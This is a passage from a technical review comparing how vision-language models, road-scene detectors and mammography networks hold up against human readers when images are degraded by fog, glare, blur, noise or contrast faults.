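| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 42.3% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 37.2% |

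Glare lowers the three general models' scores the most. Mammen and colleagues simulate it by adding a bright patch at a random place in the image, with a completely white centre that hides any object there. Fog lowers the same models' scores by only about 1.5 to 3 points. That drop can't be fairly compared with the 60 points people lost in DriveBench's fog, because the two fogs come from different formulas and nobody measured how hard the newer one is for people.

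Mammen and colleagues conclude that models can still make some use of corrupted images. The drops in accuracy on NuScenes-QA-mini support this, since corrupting the images would not affect a model that ignored them. The exception is DriveFusionQA-4B, whose accuracy rises slightly under every corruption, possibly because it hardly uses the images. Mammen and colleagues did not test the models without images, so neither this rise nor the flat scores on the theory questions has a confirmed explanation. Two of the question sets they used provide little evidence about robustness, because no model scored above 20% on one and the other has only 50 questions.

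Mammen and colleagues also tested a method that emphasises the parts of the image the model attends to, without retraining the model. On NuScenes-QA-mini, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy under glare by 5.4 points, recovering a little under half of the accuracy lost to glare, and left its accuracy on clean images almost unchanged. So the glare-covered images still contained some evidence that the model had failed to use. The method did not help Gemma4-E4B under glare and made LLaVA-OneVision-7B slightly worse.

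*GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a set of driving questions that depend on the region, includes the no-image test that Mammen and colleagues lack. When there is no image, its instructions tell the model to pick exactly one option from general knowledge, which should discourage the refusals that complicate DriveBench's black-image results. Three of the stronger models lose 11 to 17 points of accuracy without the image but only 1 to 4 points with corrupted images. With corrupted images, they therefore keep at least 64%, and perhaps as much as 94%, of the accuracy that the image gave them. *GeoDrive-Bench* attributes this to the models reading the broad layout of a scene, which survives corruption, and seldom depending on details such as particular signs and lane markings. The accuracy of an older model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, stays within about two points whether it gets a clean image, a corrupted one or none.

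### Answers that never change

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* also tests whether models use the image, by blurring it in seven steps. The test covers twelve general question sets, only one of which consists of real-world scenes like those a driver might see, and it includes no human participants. The share of answers that stayed the same at every blur level was 32% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 29% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48% for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

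An answer that stays the same as blur increases can be reasonable if enough of the evidence is still visible, but the model may instead be relying on what is usually true. When asked what some cows were eating, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hay" at every blur level, although the correct answer in the key was grain. As the blur increased, its explanation shifted from what was in the picture to what cows usually eat.

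The unchanged answers were also as accurate as before. On a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur, while about half of the answers never changed and 93.3% of those were correct. A model that used every sharp photograph properly could produce very similar figures, so they aren't strong evidence that the model didn't need the image. Suppose a model answers 93% of the questions correctly with sharp photographs, then answers "no" to everything once the blur hides the objects. Its original "no" answers, about half of the total, stay the same, and about 93% of them are correct. Its overall accuracy falls to about 50%.

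The overall scores suggest that the models did use the images on these question sets. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 68.1% of all 42,078 questions correctly with clean images and 34.1% with the strongest blur, slightly below the 37.8% it got with no image. By contrast, its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B, lost only 2.5 points on DriveBench's perception questions when the images were black. The models differ, but much of the contrast is probably because DriveBench's perception questions are unusually easy to answer from their wording.

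Even a model that has the evidence may not use it. The same work includes 197 pairs of undegraded images, each with a normal image and a version edited to change a familiar count, such as an ostrich with a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer for the edited image. The researchers trained small networks to read the count from the model's internal state at each layer. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar count, the correct count was clearly readable partway through, before later layers shifted towards the familiar one.

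This finding affects how to read a flat curve on corrupted driving frames, because a sharper picture would not help a model that already represents the right answer internally but gives the usual one. The edited images were not driving scenes and the models were small, so it is not known whether the same thing happens when a larger model answers "going ahead" about a turning car.

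## Road-scene detectors and segmentation networks on degraded images

A box detector has to mark where each pedestrian or car is, whereas a multimodal model asked about a foggy street can fall back on the most common answer. This makes a detector's drop in score on degraded images easier to interpret. Darkness often lowers a detector's score by half or more. Fog can reduce it by almost nothing or by about half, depending on how thick the fog is and how the detector was trained.

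### How a detector loses a pedestrian

A detector's early layers turn the frame into features, numbers that respond to edges and textures and then to larger shapes such as legs or wheels. Later layers use these features to propose boxes, each with a class and a score between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. Suppose a pedestrian scores 0.8 in clear air and the threshold is 0.5. Fog weakens the outline, the features respond less, and the score drops to 0.3. The software then discards the pedestrian's box, even though the network proposed it. A lower threshold would bring the box back, along with false boxes around posts and tree trunks. A blurred outline can also shift a box so far off the pedestrian that the error counts as both a miss and a false box.

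Detectors and segmentation networks tend to miss distant objects first as fog thickens. In the standard model of fog, the fraction of contrast left at distance d is e^(−βd), where β is the density of the fog. At β = 0.02 per metre, a pedestrian 20 metres away keeps 67% of their contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. The distant pedestrian is also a fifth as tall in the image.

Researchers usually score detectors by average precision (AP), the area under the curve of precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of objects found). Mean AP, or mAP, averages AP over classes. A predicted box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A stricter version averages the scores over minimum overlaps from 50% to 95%.

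A detector given a black image would return the same boxes for every frame, or none, and these would rarely match a real object. Its average precision (AP) on black images is therefore close to zero, so the share of AP it retains on degraded frames needs no correction for guessing. A segmentation network would score somewhat higher on black images, because nearly every frame has road at the bottom and sky at the top. The usual metric, mean intersection over union (mIoU), limits this advantage because it measures the overlap between predicted and true pixels for each class and then averages the classes, so pedestrians count as much as road.

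### From the 2019 benchmark to real weather

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to three detection datasets in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions and then classifies them, kept 60% of its average precision (AP) on the simplest photographs, 50% on a harder set and 33% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects. On Cityscapes, its AP fell from 36.4 to 12.2. The 60% figure uses a more lenient version of AP than the other two, so scoring may explain part of the difference.

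The amount of pixel change did not predict how much detection performance fell. Impulse noise changes only a few pixels but reduced performance far more than fog or brightness changes, which alter the whole image but preserve its local structure. Michaelis and colleagues also found that a larger feature extractor raised AP on clean and corrupted images by about the same number of points, except under blur. With more elaborate later layers, detectors still retained only about 50% of their clean-image AP on corrupted images. They concluded that later layers can't recover information lost during feature extraction.

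Newer detectors still lose accuracy steadily as images become more degraded. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) shows this on everyday photographs for RT-DETR and three recent versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime frames and tested them in real fog, rain and snow and at night (*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*). Each detector's mAP fell by 0–3% in fog, 19–35% in rain, 16–24% in snow and 50–63% at night, relative to its score on clear frames. The table gives the results for YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five on clear frames.

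| YOLO11m, AP × 100 | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 83 | 83 | 78 | 84 | 65 |
| Pedestrians | 64 | 57 | 49 | 58 | 42 |
| Buses | 62 | 69 | 30 | 26 | 14 |
| Trucks | 63 | 66 | 50 | 39 | 6 |
| Mean | 68 | 69 | 52 | 52 | 32 |

The loss at night depends heavily on a small number of buses and trucks. The night frames contain 2,000 cars and 829 pedestrians but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and each class counts for a quarter of the mean. YOLO11m loses about 27% on cars and pedestrians alone, compared with 54% across all four classes. In fog, the average obscures a 10% loss on pedestrians because scores on the 23 buses were higher than in clear weather.

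YOLO11m's extra errors on pedestrians at night are mostly misses. At the operating points that Mahin and colleagues report, its precision hardly changes (75% in clear weather and 74% at night), but its recall falls from 55% to 36%. A person checking only the boxes it draws would notice little difference, because missed pedestrians have no boxes.

The clear frames and the bad-weather frames come from different datasets, so the results mix the effect of weather with differences in places and cameras. This may be why fog appears to improve bus detection. Averaged over the four conditions, Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clear score and YOLO11m kept 75%, but YOLO11m was still more accurate. The transformer-based detector DETR kept 69%. Its mAP was low even on clear frames, at 28, so its result could be due to either its design or poor training under the shared settings.

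### Corrupted frames from several cameras

Corrupting images artificially avoids the problem of unmatched scenes. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) applied eight corruptions at three severities to nuScenes driving frames. Its benchmark, RoboBEV, tests networks that combine images from the cameras around a car and place objects on an overhead map. The table shows the share of its score on clean images that each of four such detectors kept, averaged over severities.

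| Corruption | DETR3D | BEVFormer (base) | SOLOFusion (fusion) | BEVerse (swin-t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 95% | 81% | 80% | 57% |
| Fog | 93% | 79% | 83% | 60% |
| Reduced colours | 75% | 68% | 75% | 56% |
| Crashed cameras | 68% | 61% | 71% | 68% |
| Darkness | 66% | 49% | 49% | 13% |
| Motion blur | 63% | 52% | 68% | 57% |
| Lost frames | 62% | 58% | 64% | 65% |
| Snow | 45% | 36% | 26% | 14% |

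BEVerse scored slightly higher than DETR3D on clean frames but lost almost all of its score in darkness and snow. It estimates how far away each part of the image is before placing objects on the map, a step that DETR3D and BEVFormer skip. Xie and colleagues found that large errors in estimated distance under snow and darkness coincided with the largest drops in score. A network can therefore detect a car in the dark but still fail because it puts the car in the wrong place. A network that marked vehicles on a map instead of drawing boxes around them also did worse in darkness and snow. Its overlap with the true map fell from 0.35 to 0.20 in darkness and 0.18 in snow.

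These percentages probably make the detectors look more robust than AP would. Half of the nuScenes score is mAP. The other half rewards accurate position, size, direction, speed and attributes, but only for objects the network finds. In another test, RoboBEV removed most of the laser data from the input to BEVFusion, which combines cameras with LiDAR, a laser distance sensor. Its mAP fell from 69 to 8, while its nuScenes score fell only from 71 to 33.

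Darkness affects detectors much less when they have LiDAR. In the dark, camera-only BEVFusion's nuScenes score fell from 41 to 11, while the version with both sensors fell from 71 to 68. LiDAR alone scored 69, so the dark camera images made the combined system slightly worse. A newer combined system, *MambaFusion* (2026), lost 8.55% of its mAP on a different benchmark with 20 corruptions, also called nuScenes-C. We can't infer much from these small losses about how well a network could do with only the camera frame, which is all that GPT-4o or a driver at a screen would get.

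### Thin fog, thick fog and unfamiliar fog

Michaelis and colleagues also tested Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes frames with realistic synthetic fog at three densities. Its AP fell from 36.4 in clear air to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7. The three fogs have visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres, if visibility means the distance at which 5% of contrast survives. Real fog can be much thicker. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes DENSE, a set of real recordings with visibilities of 20 to 100 metres. Detectors that do well in synthetic fog may still fail in such fog.

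Distribution shift caused part of the AP loss in synthetic fog. When Michaelis and colleagues also trained the network on copies of the training images repainted in the textures of artworks, AP in the thickest fog rose from 18.7 to 26.2 and AP in clear air almost stayed the same. The added images contained no fog, so the foggy frames must have contained information that the original network did not use. At least 7.5 of the 17.7 points lost, or about 42%, were therefore recoverable.

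Training on images with artificial bad weather has had less consistent results. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025), training on images with generated fog, rain, snow and darkness raised Faster R-CNN's AP for pedestrians by up to 7 points in rain and at night, but made no clear difference to YOLO.

### Detectors that take words and models that answer in them

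Open-vocabulary detectors lie between specialist networks and multimodal models. They take object names as text and return boxes. Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, tested three of them (OWL-ViT, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO) on corrupted photographs and found marked changes in performance, even at the mildest severity, the only one they used. However, the text for each photograph listed the categories present. The detectors still had to locate the objects, but they didn't have to work out which categories to look for and couldn't report absent ones. Nobody could supply such a list in advance for a street camera.

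*Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) tests 15 corruptions at five severities and finds Grounding DINO the most robust in complex scenes. Both studies compare open-vocabulary detectors only with one another, so neither shows whether such a detector is more robust to fog than an ordinary YOLO.

Cheng and Li provide the most direct comparison of specialist networks with multimodal models. The multimodal models never received the networks' labels, so the study can't show whether a segmentation error causes a wrong description.

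Cheng and Li measure two kinds of error in the descriptions. The hallucination rate is the average share of the named object classes that are not in the scene. The critical omission rate is the share of frames in which the model leaves out at least one safety-critical class in the scene, such as pedestrians or traffic signs. The table gives both rates for Qwen2-VL at the highest severity of each corruption.

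| Frames | DeepLabV3+ mIoU | Mask2Former mIoU | Qwen2-VL hallucination rate | Qwen2-VL omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77% | 64% | 12% | 72% |
| Low light | 26% | 49% | 15% | 70% |
| Motion blur | 43% | 42% | 17% | 86% |
| Occlusion | 41% | 35% | 9% | 78% |

In the darkest frames, DeepLabV3+ lost two thirds of its score, while Qwen2-VL's error rates hardly changed. These figures from Cheng and Li are nearly the opposite of their own description, which calls the segmentation losses moderate and the multimodal failures severe. DeepLabV3+ also lost much more on some classes than on others. If the numbered classes follow Cityscapes' usual order, its score in the darkest frames fell from 98% to 82% on road, from 78% to 38% on pedestrians and from 74% to 14% on traffic signs.

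Cheng and Li report a moderate correlation between worse segmentation and more omissions, but their printed averages support this only for some pairs of models. Calculated from those averages over the ten conditions, the correlation between Qwen2-VL's omission rate and mIoU is about −0.6 with Mask2Former but only −0.1 with DeepLabV3+. For SigLIP, which picks objects from a list, the correlations are about +0.9 and +0.7, so it omitted *fewer* critical objects in the conditions where the networks did worst. Cheng and Li found little relation between segmentation and either hallucinations or safety judgements.

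The omission rates are hard to interpret because Qwen2-VL omitted something critical from 72% of its descriptions of clean frames. The prompt asked only for a description of the scene, and someone who saw a traffic sign might not mention it. Every omission rate in the study is also a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 frames per condition. If so, the change from 72% to 70% in the dark is a difference of one frame.

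A system that answers in words can still fail almost completely in fog. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, to measure how well systems name the objects in a scene. Camera-based description scored 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, neither of which appeared in training, with hallucination rates above 90%. Versions that used radar stayed above 0.44 in all weather. Mammen and colleagues found only small losses in fog, but they used different fog and models, and their systems answered questions, which is easier to do correctly by guessing than naming objects from scratch.

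### People and detectors on the same frames

*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (Zhang, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) compared detectors with two experts who marked pedestrians in frames from the Caltech dataset, recorded from a car in Los Angeles. The experts saw single frames in random order, so they, like the detectors, could not use motion. When set to find about 95% of pedestrians, the best detectors made ten times as many errors as the experts.

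That gap is out of date. The best detector in the comparison had an average miss rate of 18.5%, and *Pedestrian Detection with Autoregressive Network Phases* (2018) reported 6.45% on the same measure.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the detector missed small pedestrians because these pedestrians covered too few pixels. They had first suspected blur and bad exposure, which were common in images of small pedestrians, but the detector's scores showed no relation to blur or contrast. This doesn't rule out harm from blur, since ordinary frames probably vary much less in blur than the corrupted ones in a benchmark.

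*Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (2018) comes closer to a test in poor visibility. It compares people and detectors on the same pairs of colour and thermal images from the KAIST dataset, in which a pedestrian may be invisible in one of the two images. At about one false detection per 50 images, the detectors missed eight times as many pedestrians as people did. The paper attributes the gap to people's prior knowledge, which lets them tell a statue from a person, for example. It gives no separate result for pedestrians who were invisible in the colour image, so people's advantage may not come from seeing better in the dark.

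Neither study degraded its images. Michaelis and colleagues remark that objects Faster R-CNN missed in added snow were still clearly visible to the human eye, but they did not test people. DriveBench tested people, and its 15 corruptions include all eight kinds in RoboBEV. Fog was among the least harmful of the eight for most of RoboBEV's detectors, but people in DriveBench did no better than guessing in fog. Because the tasks differed and there were so few human answers, these results can't show whether people or detectors perform better in fog.

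## Mammograms: specialist networks and radiologists on the same degraded images

Researchers have tested specialist networks and radiologists on the same degraded mammograms, a kind of comparison that none of the driving studies above made. Blur made malignant microcalcifications harder for both radiologists and networks to recognise, but on soft tissue lesions, such as masses, it harmed only the networks' performance. In a separate test with five kinds of degradation, two commercial systems lost accuracy while radiologists did not, although one system remained much more accurate than the radiologists even on the most degraded images.

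### Isolating the effect of blur

Makino and colleagues had ten radiologists read 720 exams at randomly chosen severities of blur. The mildest of the eight blurs mainly weakened detail finer than about 0.17 mm on the breast, and the strongest weakened detail finer than about 4 mm.

The researchers trained five networks of each of two designs on mammograms from the same hospital system. GMIC, the newer and more accurate design, examines a whole image and then zooms in on suspicious parts, much as a radiologist does, but it handles only one image at a time. DMV processes several views together but does not zoom. The conclusions were the same for both designs, so being unable to zoom or to use several views together probably doesn't explain why networks and radiologists responded differently to blur.

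Simply counting "malignant" verdicts at each severity could mislead, because a cautious radiologist might by chance have received many of the most blurred exams. The statistical model that Makino and colleagues used to fill in missing readings also avoids this problem. It gives the chance that a reader calls a breast malignant as:

P("malignant") = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term b depends on the type of lesion, μ on the particular case, and ν on the reader's habits with that type of lesion. The effect of blur, γ, has a separate value for each blur severity and lesion type. This invented example shows two radiologists judging the same mass.

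| Reader and image (invented) | b | μ | ν | γ | Sum | Chance of "malignant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious reader, sharp | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Less cautious reader, blurred | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Cautious reader, sharp | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Cautious reader, blurred | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.7 | −1 | −1.2 | 23% |

A reader's caution and the image's blur can each lower the chance of a "malignant" verdict to 45%, and a single reading can't show which was responsible. The model can separate them with many readings, because a reader's caution is the same at every severity and a lesion's subtlety is the same for every reader. The model attributes any remaining variation with severity to γ. A network's calibrated score of 0.7 counted as 70% of a "malignant" verdict and 30% of the opposite one.

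Makino and colleagues take two measures from the model. The first, predictive confidence, is γ. A negative value means that blur makes a "malignant" verdict less likely, whether or not that verdict would be right. The second, class separability, reflects correctness by measuring how far apart the predictions for malignant and other breasts are. For yes-or-no verdicts, it equals the share of malignant breasts called malignant minus the share of other breasts called malignant. A reader who flags 80% of the cancers and 10% of the other breasts scores 0.7.

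The model groups lesions by type without separating malignant from benign, so γ is the same for both kinds of mass. If a blur made malignant masses look less suspicious and benign masses more suspicious, the two shifts would partly cancel in γ, and the model could fail to capture much of the loss of class separability.

The human results also depend on few readings of cancers. Ten radiologists each read 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, which gives 300 readings, or about 33 for each of the nine severities. If radiologists catch 70% of such lesions, a detection rate estimated from 33 independent readings has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Fitting the model to all the readings together reduces this uncertainty somewhat, but a moderate loss at any one severity could still go unnoticed.

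### Microcalcifications: both lose

Blur lowered the predictive confidence and class separability of both radiologists and networks on microcalcifications. The radiologists' class separability fell steadily under the milder blurs and levelled off under the strongest, perhaps because they could no longer see the microcalcifications at all. The networks' class separability stayed constant under the milder blurs and fell under the strongest.

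In their 2020 preprint, Makino and colleagues concluded from these curves that networks and radiologists use different fine detail to recognise microcalcifications. In the 2022 published version, they call the differences "nuanced" and leave the question open. The later reading is safer because the study had only 26 breasts with malignant microcalcifications, and some of those may also have had a soft tissue lesion.

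Networks trained on blurred mammograms coped better with blurred microcalcifications than the radiologists in the study, who had no comparable training. Makino and colleagues think this could be an advantage in clinical practice. However, a hospital would have to know in advance what kind of blur to train for.

### Soft tissue lesions: only the networks lose

Blur had almost no effect on radiologists' predictive confidence or class separability for masses, asymmetries and tissue distortions, but it lowered both measures for networks trained on sharp images.

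The radiologists could see most of the blurs. Previous research cited by Makino and colleagues found that radiologists notice simulated motion blur from about 0.4 mm. Only the three mildest severities are below that, and the conclusions hold when those three are excluded.

Makino and colleagues infer that the networks use fine detail that radiologists ignore, perhaps because networks tend to rely on texture more than on shape. Removing the detail changed the networks' answers, which is good evidence that they use it. The evidence that radiologists ignore it is weaker. The result shows that they can manage without the detail, but they may still use it when it is there. For example, a radiologist who can recognise a mass either by its sharp edges or by its overall shape and density would still recognise it after blur removed the edges.

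The networks could also work without the detail that blurring removes, since retraining on blurred images restored most of their class separability. Retraining reduced the fall in predictive confidence but did not eliminate it, so a hospital that kept its old recall threshold might miss some cancers that the retrained network still ranked correctly.

The preprint called the networks' fine detail "spurious" because radiologists did well without it. The published version drops the word, which seems right, because a cue can be unnecessary and still be a genuine sign of disease. The preprint also offered an explanation that the published version leaves out. It suggested that networks look mainly at the borders of soft tissue lesions, and radiologists mainly at the bright areas inside them. Blur removes the borders but leaves the brightness inside. If this explanation were true, networks would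 also do worse in patients with dense breasts, where surrounding tissue often obscures the borders. But Makino and colleagues also tested where in the image the networks find the fine detail they use, and the results do not fit this explanation well.

### Blurring inside and outside the marked regions

Seven radiologists read 120 of the exams unblurred, including all those with cancer. When they judged a breast malignant, they drew boxes roughly 250 pixels square around the regions they found most suspicious, up to three in each view. Makino and colleagues then blurred each image inside the boxes, outside them or everywhere, and gave the blurred versions to networks trained on sharp images. They repeated the analysis with each radiologist's boxes and averaged the results.

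For microcalcifications, mild blurring inside the boxes that radiologists had marked harmed the networks' performance roughly as much as blurring the whole image, while mild blurring outside the boxes made little difference. As the blur became stronger, blurring inside the boxes stopped doing further harm, but blurring outside them continued to make the networks worse. So the networks took most of the finest detail from the marked microcalcifications and some coarser detail from elsewhere.

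With soft tissue lesions, blurring outside the boxes did about as much harm as blurring the whole image. Blurring inside them did less, but the published version is inconsistent about how much less. Its text describes a limited fall in class separability, while a figure caption describes very little effect. Either way, much of the fine detail that the networks used was scattered over parts of the breast the radiologists had not marked. The border explanation fits poorly because a lesion's border should normally fall inside a box, though it could still be partly right if some masses were too big for the boxes.

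The result has other possible explanations. The area outside the boxes is much larger than the area inside, so blurring it changes far more of the image. An image that is sharp in three small squares and blurred everywhere else is also unlike anything the networks had trained on, which may account for some of the harm. Blurring boxes of the same size at random places, and repeating the test with networks trained on partly blurred images, would help separate these effects. The radiologists drew boxes only on breasts they judged malignant, so the boxes don't cover cancers they missed.

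The boxes also don't show everything a radiologist uses. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans build on the finding that medical experts can quickly tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones with better than chance accuracy, even before anyone could locate an abnormality. The experts draw this impression, known as the gist, from the whole image. Raat and Evans tested whether expert radiologists could still get it from high-pass filtered mammograms, which, unlike blurred ones, lose coarse structure and keep fine detail. Their title indicates that this detail contains early signs of cancer. If they are right, networks that use fine detail from across the whole breast may be using some of the same evidence as an experienced radiologist's first impression, and not only accidental patterns.

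### Five image faults and two commercial systems

Sarah Verboom and colleagues, at Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen, compared radiologists with commercial systems on a wider range of faults. Their abstract appears in ESR's *Research Presentation Session*, from the European Society of Radiology's 2025 congress. They used 80 screening mammograms, of which 40 showed cancer, 20 a benign finding and 20 nothing abnormal. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* (2025) lists the five faults that they simulated:

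- lower spatial resolution, which blurs the image
- quantum noise, the grain that comes from a low X-ray dose
- correlated noise, in which neighbouring pixels vary together
- contrast that is too high
- contrast that is too low

They simulated each fault at the lowest quality that radiologists would accept and at a realistic quality that radiologists would reject. These levels probably come from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *How does image quality affect radiologists’ perceived ability for image interpretation* (Boita, van Engen and colleagues, 2021). In that study, fifteen radiologists saw seven versions of each mammogram, from the original to the most degraded, and were told where any lesion was. They picked the worst version they still considered acceptable for interpretation.

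The radiologists tolerated very little change in contrast, usually stopping at the original or the first degraded version. They accepted more quantum noise, equivalent to a dose reduction of about 30% for images with calcifications and 45% for images with soft tissue lesions or no lesion. They also accepted more blur on soft tissue images, where the median was the fifth version, than on calcifications, where it was 3.5. This agrees with Makino and colleagues' finding that blur harms radiologists more on microcalcifications. However, the radiologists were giving opinions about images whose lesions they already knew, so their answers don't measure how many lesions they would have found.

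In Verboom and colleagues' study, two unnamed commercial systems and thirteen radiologists from five countries gave each mammogram a probability of malignancy and a recall decision. The researchers set the systems' recall threshold to match the radiologists' specificity on the standard images. The table gives the AUC and the share of recall decisions unchanged from the standard image.

| Observer and measure | Standard quality | Lowest acceptable | Unacceptable |
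|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| System A, AUC | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| System B, AUC | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Radiologists, same recall decision | – | 83% | 82% |
| System A, same recall decision | – | 75% | 68% |
| System B, same recall decision | – | 80% | 78% |

The degradation affected system B more than the radiologists, but system B's AUC on the unacceptable images was 0.11 higher than theirs on the standard images. On this evidence, a hospital choosing a reader for poor mammograms would prefer system B to these radiologists, and the radiologists to system A. System A's AUC on the unacceptable images had a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.74, so it was not clearly better than guessing.

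System A lost 0.11 of AUC, half of its margin over guessing, and system B lost 0.08, less than a fifth of its margin. On a log-odds scale, however, system B lost about twice as much as system A, because the same drop in AUC is larger on that scale when it starts from 0.95 than when it starts from 0.72.

With only 80 mammograms, chance could explain some of these losses. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if degradation had no real effect. For system B it is 0.25 at the lowest acceptable quality and 0.02 at the unacceptable one. For system A it is 0.47 and 0.06. Only system B's fall in AUC on the unacceptable images is therefore significant at the usual 0.05 level. The abstract also reports no test of whether either system's AUC fell by more than the radiologists' did, which is what the paper's title claims. Such a test is needed because a significant fall for one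 observer and no significant change for another do not by themselves show that the two changes differ.

The p-values for the recall decisions seem to compare each system with the radiologists. System A was less consistent than the radiologists, with p = 0.06 for acceptable images and p = 0.001 for unacceptable ones. System B's p-values were 0.47 and 0.27, respectively, so there is no good evidence that its decisions changed more often than a radiologist's.

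The raw percentages probably understate the gap between systems and radiologists. A system with fixed weights normally makes the same decision for the same image, so the degradation caused all of its changes. Radiologists sometimes change their minds when they reread an identical mammogram, so some of the 17 or 18% of decisions they changed would have changed without any degradation. The abstract doesn't give a figure for repeated readings of the standard images.

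The radiologists may also have performed slightly worse on the degraded images, even though their AUC stayed constant. In *Validation of a candidate instrument to assess image quality in digital mammography* (Boita, van Engen and colleagues, 2021), fourteen radiologists read 80 mammograms, with the same mix of cancers, benign findings and normal cases, at four levels of quality. The two studies overlap in design and researchers, so some of the readings may be the same. There were no large differences between quality levels, but the partial AUC, which covers only part of the curve, was 0.070 at the best level and 0.066, 0.061 and 0.062 at the others.

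Verboom and colleagues' published figures combine all five faults and all types of lesion, so readers can't tell whether noise, blur or contrast lowered performance, or whether radiologists lost accuracy on calcifications and made up for it on other lesions. Merging lesion types hid a difference of this kind in Makino and colleagues' data. Verboom told AuntMinnieEurope that the team plans a larger test that would look at the faults separately.

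### Real mammograms taken with different settings

Simulated faults don't show how much ordinary variation between mammograms matters. A team led by William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute examined this in *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025). They used 28,278 screening mammograms from 22,626 women, taken between 2010 and 2019. A cancer diagnosis followed within a year for 324 of the mammograms. The team tested the eleven best networks from an open competition, the DREAM Challenge, and an ensemble that combined them.

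The team tested whether seven features of how each mammogram was taken, including X-ray exposure, compression force and breast thickness, went with better or worse performance. They adjusted for several clinical factors. Differences in these features went with changes of up to 10 percentage points in the share of cancers caught and 5 points in specificity, and some affected only one kind of observer:

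| Change of one standard deviation | Ensemble's specificity | Radiologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|
| More X-ray exposure | 4.5 points lower (p < 0.001) | No clear change (p = 0.44) |
| More compression force | No clear change (p = 0.60) | 1.3 points lower (p < 0.001) |

In 10,000 exams of healthy women, these changes would mean about 450 more false alarms from the ensemble and 130 more from radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that a higher tube voltage was associated with slightly higher specificity for both and little difference in the share of cancers caught.

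Higher exposure and firmer compression were each associated with more false alarms for one kind of observer, although both should make a mammogram easier to read. More exposure normally reduces noise, and firmer compression spreads out the tissue. These settings are therefore not degradations like blur or added noise, and the results don't fit a simple account in which poor images harm networks more than people. An image that looks better to a radiologist may not be easier for a network to read.

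The exposure settings may also not be the cause. Thicker and denser breasts usually need more exposure, and they may cause a network to make errors for other reasons that the statistical adjustment did not fully account for. Researchers can avoid this problem with a phantom, a physical model of a breast that they can X-ray repeatedly at different settings, as in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*. Only the exposure then changes, but a phantom lacks the variety of real breasts and cancers.

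Lotter's team had far more mammograms than Makino or Verboom, but each came with only the settings that a technologist chose for that woman. Makino and Verboom have stronger evidence about cause because they could compare a mammogram with a degraded copy of itself. Both found that networks can lose accuracy where radiologists do not, and this finding deserves more weight than their small samples alone would suggest, at least for the kinds of blur, noise and contrast they simulated.

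## General and medical multimodal models on degraded scans

Multimodal models lose a few points of accuracy on average when scans are degraded, and medical models lose about as much as general ones. The largest test, MedQ-Deg, uses images that radiologists judged readable but includes no answers from radiologists. In smaller tests, many models did so badly on clean scans that they had little accuracy to lose.

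### Scans that radiologists judged readable

MedQ-Deg contains 24,894 multiple-choice questions, which Liu and colleagues drew from three existing medical question sets. It covers seven kinds of images: MRI, CT, X-ray, ultrasound, endoscopy, magnified photographs of skin, and stained tissue under a microscope. They used 18 degradations. For each clean image, they randomly picked three that suit that kind of imaging and applied each at two severities. Some degradations, such as blur and rotation, can affect any image. Others imitate problems specific to a particular kind of machine, such as a CT scanner reconstructing an image from too few X-ray angles.

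Three radiologists set the two severity levels so that diagnostic features stay intact at the milder level and diagnosis is hard but feasible at the stronger one. They also reviewed the finished questions, but could only keep or discard each one, and Liu and colleagues don't report any diagnoses made by the radiologists.

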